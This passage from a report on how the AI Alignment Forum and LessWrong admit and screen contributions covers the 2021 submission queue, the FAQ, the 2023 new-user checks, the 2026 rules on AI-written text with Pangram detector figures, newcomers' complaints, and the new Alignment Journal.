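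Hase asked whether this was worse than never having a trial, since most people were shut out already. Habryka's last objection is therefore weak. Someone who failed a trial could have gone back to posting on LessWrong, unless the team had closed that route too. The risk of angry applicants is a more convincing objection, and Hase accepted that trials might make everyone feel worse. But Hase instinctively suspected that a community that had no place for them was too unhealthy to grow or did not want to, and expected other researchers to react the same way.

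The other obvious option was a queue in which authors would submit work directly to the Alignment Forum and moderators would decide whether it appeared on both sites or on neither. Habryka agreed that newcomers would find this easier to understand, but objected that authors might spend dozens of hours on a post before learning whether anyone would see it, and might wait days without a vote or reply. On LessWrong they got responses immediately and benefited from them even if nobody promoted the post. Votes there also helped members decide what to promote. Habryka wanted authors to think of promotion as a bonus, and said that in interviews this seemed to make people publish earlier and resent rejection less.

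Hase objected that authors who posted on LessWrong could only wait and hope for promotion. Hase wanted to be able to request it and find out why a request had failed. Habryka was happy with the first part. Authors could post on LessWrong, wait a day, then ask on Intercom and get a clear answer within 24 hours. He received one or two such requests a month and could easily handle ten times as many.

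He thought giving reasons was impractical because feedback on every submission would take two or three people working full time. He also thought that rejecting most work without an explanation would make authors feel angry and powerless. Hase replied that the team already did this, since authors could not tell when members looked at their posts or how they decided. Hase thought even one sentence, given only to authors who asked, would be an improvement, and that nobody would feel cheated by a short answer if the team had said in advance to expect one.

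Habryka had estimated the staff needed for a much larger service than the one Hase described. At ten times the existing rate, he would have had 10 to 20 requests a month, and giving a one-sentence reason for each would not have needed two or three full-time staff. More people would probably have asked once they knew they could get a reason, but the team could have tried it before assuming there would be too many requests.

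Habryka conceded that his system worked badly for authors who saw little value in posting on LessWrong. They still had to do all the writing first, with less certainty than under an ordinary submission system and less recourse than at a journal. He called Hase a good representative of this group. When Hase asked that the discussion lead to definite changes, Habryka began to sketch a review queue.

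## The review queue of 2021 and access since then

In August 2021, about two months after Hase's complaint, the team turned Habryka's sketch into a working procedure. Non-members could now submit posts and comments on the Alignment Forum itself, without going to LessWrong first. The team set out the steps in a new FAQ for the AI Alignment Forum:

1. The author writes a post or comment on the Alignment Forum and submits it.
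2. The text appears on LessWrong straight away. Anyone can read and discuss it there, and the author can still edit it.
3. Within three days, the administrators decide whether to accept it for the Alignment Forum as well. They can take the reaction on LessWrong into account.
4. If they reject it, they give the author at least one sentence of explanation. The text stays on LessWrong.

Authors who had already published something on LessWrong could ask the team by chat or email to consider it.

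Ruben Bloom of the LessWrong team wrote *AF Non Member Submission Success*, the message that authors see after submitting. He repeated the three-day deadline and told authors they could find their pending submissions on their profile pages. Until then, authors had no way to tell whether anyone was considering their work.

### From the sketch to the queue

Habryka had first suggested a deadline of three business days. The team dropped the word "business", so an author who submitted on a Friday could expect an answer by Monday instead of Wednesday.

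Publishing submissions immediately on LessWrong dealt with his main objection to queues, that authors might wait days without a vote or a reply. He had also considered letting authors choose to have their work appear either on the Alignment Forum or nowhere, but thought this would be messy. He knew that his preferred design would make the link with LessWrong more obvious, and that this might be a drawback. He thought the team could probably handle the queue and give feedback, and said he would reverse the change if he was wrong.

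A participant in the thread suggested having the forum's members review the queue, as experienced users do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, expecting this to be faster and to cope better with growth. Habryka wanted staff to do it for a few months first to learn what problems came up, and said he might ask for volunteers after that. The FAQ says that the administrators make the decision, and that members can speed it up by discussing a submission on LessWrong, which the administrators treat as a sign that it is a good fit.

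This favors authors whom members already read. If nobody notices a newcomer's post in its first three days, the administrators can judge it only by its text.

Hase got some of the changes the complaint had asked for:

| Request | Result in August 2021 |
|---|---|
| A way to ask for work to appear on the Alignment Forum | Yes, through the queue |
| A reason for each rejection | Yes, at least one sentence |
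| A clear statement that members act as curators | Yes, in the FAQ |
| An acceptance rate, or examples of successful applicants | No |
| Trial periods | No |
| Posting and commenting without prior approval | Members only |
| Less dependence on LessWrong | No, since every submission also appears there |

The standard for membership did not change. Working on alignment professionally was not enough, "even if you are doing really great work". The team expected to offer membership only after several existing members were excited to see a person's contributions. It recommended posting on LessWrong as the best way to earn that interest, and did not mention the application form that Hase had filled in three times.

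The team did not name the members of the board that oversaw its major decisions, and it offered rejected authors no way to appeal to the board.

### An ageing FAQ

It is unclear how often the administrators met the three-day deadline. Habryka had said he would withdraw the offer if the work proved too much, but they did not withdraw it. On 2 November 2026, a page on the AI Alignment Forum still listed direct submission as an option for non-members. This is weak evidence that the queue was working well, because the team had left much of the page unchanged for five years.

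The number of members is just as uncertain. The page still listed about 50 to 100, the same figure as in August 2021. The field has grown a great deal since then, and the team may have admitted many more people without updating the page.

Readers had pointed out for years that the page was out of date. One had found it in late 2021, and it was the first clear advice they had seen on getting into the field. They followed it literally, starting with *Embedded Agency*, a series by two MIRI researchers, because it was at the top of the reading list. They found the illustrated version a confusing introduction and suggested adding some of the courses that had since become available. Another reader later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability.

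The team replied that an update was overdue and that a lot of good material had come out in the past year and a half. In another reply, a team member said they planned to spend more time on the Alignment Forum soon and offered to use almost any replacement paragraph that anyone sent in. In November 2026 the page still listed the same four series. None was about interpretability, Hase's field and the one where Habryka had admitted a possible blind spot. The page also still listed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, as an organisation supporting alignment research.

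### LessWrong's checks on new users

In 2021, Habryka defended the high bar for membership partly by pointing out that anyone could write on LessWrong and get an answer. In 2023, the team made this harder for new users.

Raymond Arnold announced the change on 4 April 2023 in the LessWrong post *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Many new users were arriving, and they seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the site's standards of argument. The team planned to hide new users' comments until a moderator had approved them, and to require somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before anyone could vote. Arnold compared LessWrong to a university, which has room for students who are still learning but does not admit everyone.

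In the discussion below, a moderator told newcomers to treat a first post like an admissions essay and to explain the main point in about three sentences. Moderators were likely to reject fiction and long manifestos. Posts about AI had to meet a higher standard because there were so many of them. Someone whose post fell short could spend about 16 hours reading, then four working on one small question, and write up the result. The moderator was happy to lose people who had confused ideas about AI and would not put in those 20 hours.

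One user worried that this would discourage people from challenging the site's basic assumptions. The user did not object to rejecting yet another post suggesting that we could simply unplug a dangerous computer, but wanted newcomers to know that they could question those assumptions. A moderator thought the draft guidance already covered this by asking authors to acknowledge what others had written on the subject. The user replied that someone with a new and good argument should not have to acknowledge earlier writing.

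The moderators also drafted an answer for people who wanted to appeal, saying they would read most messages but might not reply. They planned to display rejected work publicly, with some indication of why it was rejected, so that outsiders could check their decisions. They later announced a section for rejected content, which is listed among the posts in LessWrong's *LW moderation*.

Arnold listed the relationship between moderation on the two sites as an open question. It affects the second step in the queue, where a submission is supposed to appear on LessWrong immediately. By March 2026, administrators were reviewing everything from people who had never posted or commented before, and from a smaller number of existing users, before it went live on LessWrong. The two sites share a database and most of their features, so a first submission through the Alignment Forum probably has to pass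 the same check. If so, newcomers' submissions no longer appear immediately, and a rejection on LessWrong could keep their work off both sites.

An established academic who had never used LessWrong would count as a newcomer here. Hase had been especially worried about how such people would react to the forum.

### Text written by AI

The moderators now also check whether the author wrote the text. Under LessWrong's earlier guideline on large language models (LLMs), people had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice this amounted to a ban. The team admitted that it had enforced the ban fairly consistently against new users and "very inconsistently" against existing ones.

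The March 2026 policy requires authors to put AI-written text in a marked block that shows which model produced it, or in a labelled collapsible section. The rule covers human writing that an LLM substantially edited and LLM writing that a person edited. It does not cover light editing, code or human-written posts that draw on LLM-assisted research.

The team's reason was that readers want to know what the author believes. A reader who asks why an author is so confident about a claim is not helped by the answer that an LLM wrote the sentence and the author is not confident. LLM editing can cause the same problem by adding qualifications or replacing words without the author noticing.

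An automatic detector enforces the rule by scoring the text outside the marked blocks and rejecting any post that scores above a certain threshold. The team lowered the threshold and extended automatic rejection to established users. New users are still unlikely to get a post approved if most of it is marked AI text.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his most popular posts. Nanda often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He expected readers to assume that a marked block was not worth their time. If the rule had applied earlier, he would have broken it or published the posts on his own blog.

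The moderators told Nanda that the posts were fine and that the detector scored all four at zero. They also said that light editing of a dictated draft did not count as AI writing, and one moderator offered to check borderline cases before publication if authors asked. Nanda got a personal ruling in the discussion, but a newcomer whose first post triggers the detector is in a much weaker position, because the moderators have no earlier work to compare it with and little time to investigate.

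Other users wanted the site to judge research only by its quality. One argued that anyone who used AI to produce good alignment research would have to do the work and then persuade people to read it despite its origin. A moderator asked that user to look through the public list of rejected posts and say whether unmarked AI writing would improve the site.

Ruby (2026) gave figures for the problem on 7 December in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*. Ruby is Bloom's username, and Pangram is the AI detector LessWrong uses. Users whose posts it had flagged sometimes insisted that they had not used AI, and Bloom wanted to be fair to them. Bloom also tried to win the bounty but failed.

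In mid-November, Bloom ran 1,226 passages of LessWrong text from before 2020 through the AI-text detector Pangram. The passages came from 658 authors, had a median length of 320 words, and had been picked because they seemed likely to be wrongly flagged as AI-written. Pangram flagged none of them, nor any of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predated ChatGPT.

Bloom then sampled 160 posts for each year, half from new users and half from established ones. In 2024, Pangram flagged 16% of the new users' submissions and 3% of the established users' posts. In 2026, it flagged 74% and 6%.

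With only 80 posts in each group, the 74% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The increase among established users, from about two posts to about five, is too small to mean much. The increase among new users is far too large to be chance. False alarms are also unlikely to explain it, since Pangram wrongly flags fewer than one human-written passage in 400, if the old passages were a fair test.

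The old posts may not have been a completely fair test, because they had been public for years and Pangram's developers could have used some of them to train the detector. The test also could not measure how Pangram classifies writing by people who write for themselves in 2026 but have picked up phrases from chatbots. Even so, the moderators have good reason to screen first posts. The figures cover new users' posts on LessWrong in general, so the share of AI-written work in the Alignment Forum's queue could be quite different.

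In July 2026 the moderators of the EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement, began trying out automatic labels based on a post's score from the same detector, Pangram. They had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed too much and others too little. The labels let readers decide whether to continue, whereas on LessWrong a newcomer's post with a high score may never reach readers.

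### Complaints from newcomers

One person whom LessWrong's moderators had banned wrote about it on the EA Forum. The author had proposed a measure of AI alignment based on the survival of life and wanted criticism of it. According to the author, they were first told that the post was too simple, so they added detail, and then that it was too complex, so they simplified it. A moderator wrote of having "an overall policy of not reading it in enough detail to make the call", and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author tried the chat button, direct messages and email, then posted in an open thread, which led to the ban. The author blamed gatekeeping and a lack of diversity.

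A reader on the EA Forum replied that the rejected post was scattered and very hard to follow. The author thanked the reader, agreed that the paragraphs could be better ordered, and said they would have made changes if they had received this feedback earlier.

This is only the author's side of the story, and the reader's reaction suggests that the moderators had good grounds for rejecting the post. But the reasons given, "too simple" and "too complex", were so brief that together they gave the author no idea what to fix. The dispute was about LessWrong's screening, though the author also quoted the Alignment Forum's advice that people could become members by contributing on LessWrong. That advice doesn't help someone who cannot get a first post approved.

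Another newcomer wanted a platform like Reddit, with dozens or hundreds of communities for different parts of the alignment problem, so that researchers could find collaborators more easily. The first person to reply called this superficially worse than the existing system, because LessWrong already sorted posts by tags and the EA Forum had tried subforums without much success. They also asked what had gone wrong for the newcomer, and what the newcomer hoped to do on the new site.

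The newcomer said they had to wait another five days to post again because their account was new, so they pasted the whole proposal into a comment instead. The proposal called for a specialised AI that would work only on morality. The waiting period was a LessWrong rule, but the complaint about finding collaborators applied to both sites. The Alignment Forum gathered alignment research in one place but did not divide it into communities.

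In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?* (26 November 2026), Isha Yiras Hashem complained that her posts waited more than a week for approval and that posts the moderators did not approve disappeared, so she published the essay on another forum at the same time. She thought LessWrong had become too concerned with looking important. She said people could discuss AI there "only in a particular register" and had to sound intellectually impressive whatever the subject.

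The moderators approved the essay, and Hashem added a note thanking them and admitting that the approval rather undermined her argument, though her point about the delay still stood. She was writing only about LessWrong and did not want to publish alignment research. But if the same review applies to first submissions through the Alignment Forum, a wait of more than a week would be more than twice what the team promised in 2021.

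### A journal for alignment research

In March 2026, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that may soon give researchers another way to get expert review. They argued that existing journals and machine-learning conferences serve some alignment researchers well but lack suitable reviewers for other kinds of work, and that all are too slow. Online forums and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before review, are faster, but they do not certify quality or carry much institutional weight, and good work can go unread when readers follow fashion.

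The founders were most interested in work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine-learning conference, for example because it does not improve a score on a standard test. They planned to pay reviewers and publish their names. The reviewers would write a short guide to accompany each accepted paper, explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what to be careful about. The founders also promised to publish the journal's turnaround times.

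By September, the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors and had started inviting selected authors to submit, with plans to open submissions to everyone in October. Authors can appeal to the full editorial board, and a member of a separate advisory board can hear complaints about the editors. The Alignment Forum's FAQ doesn't mention an appeal or complaints process for rejected authors.

The editors require a paper to be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now. They will reject surveys "without deep synthesis" and interpretability results that only report what researchers found inside a model. Hase and Shen's survey gave opinions as well as summaries, so it might have qualified, but an editor could easily have rejected it without review.

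People in Hase's position also cannot use a journal to reply directly to comments on the Alignment Forum. Even the founders' announcement directed readers to LessWrong for discussion.
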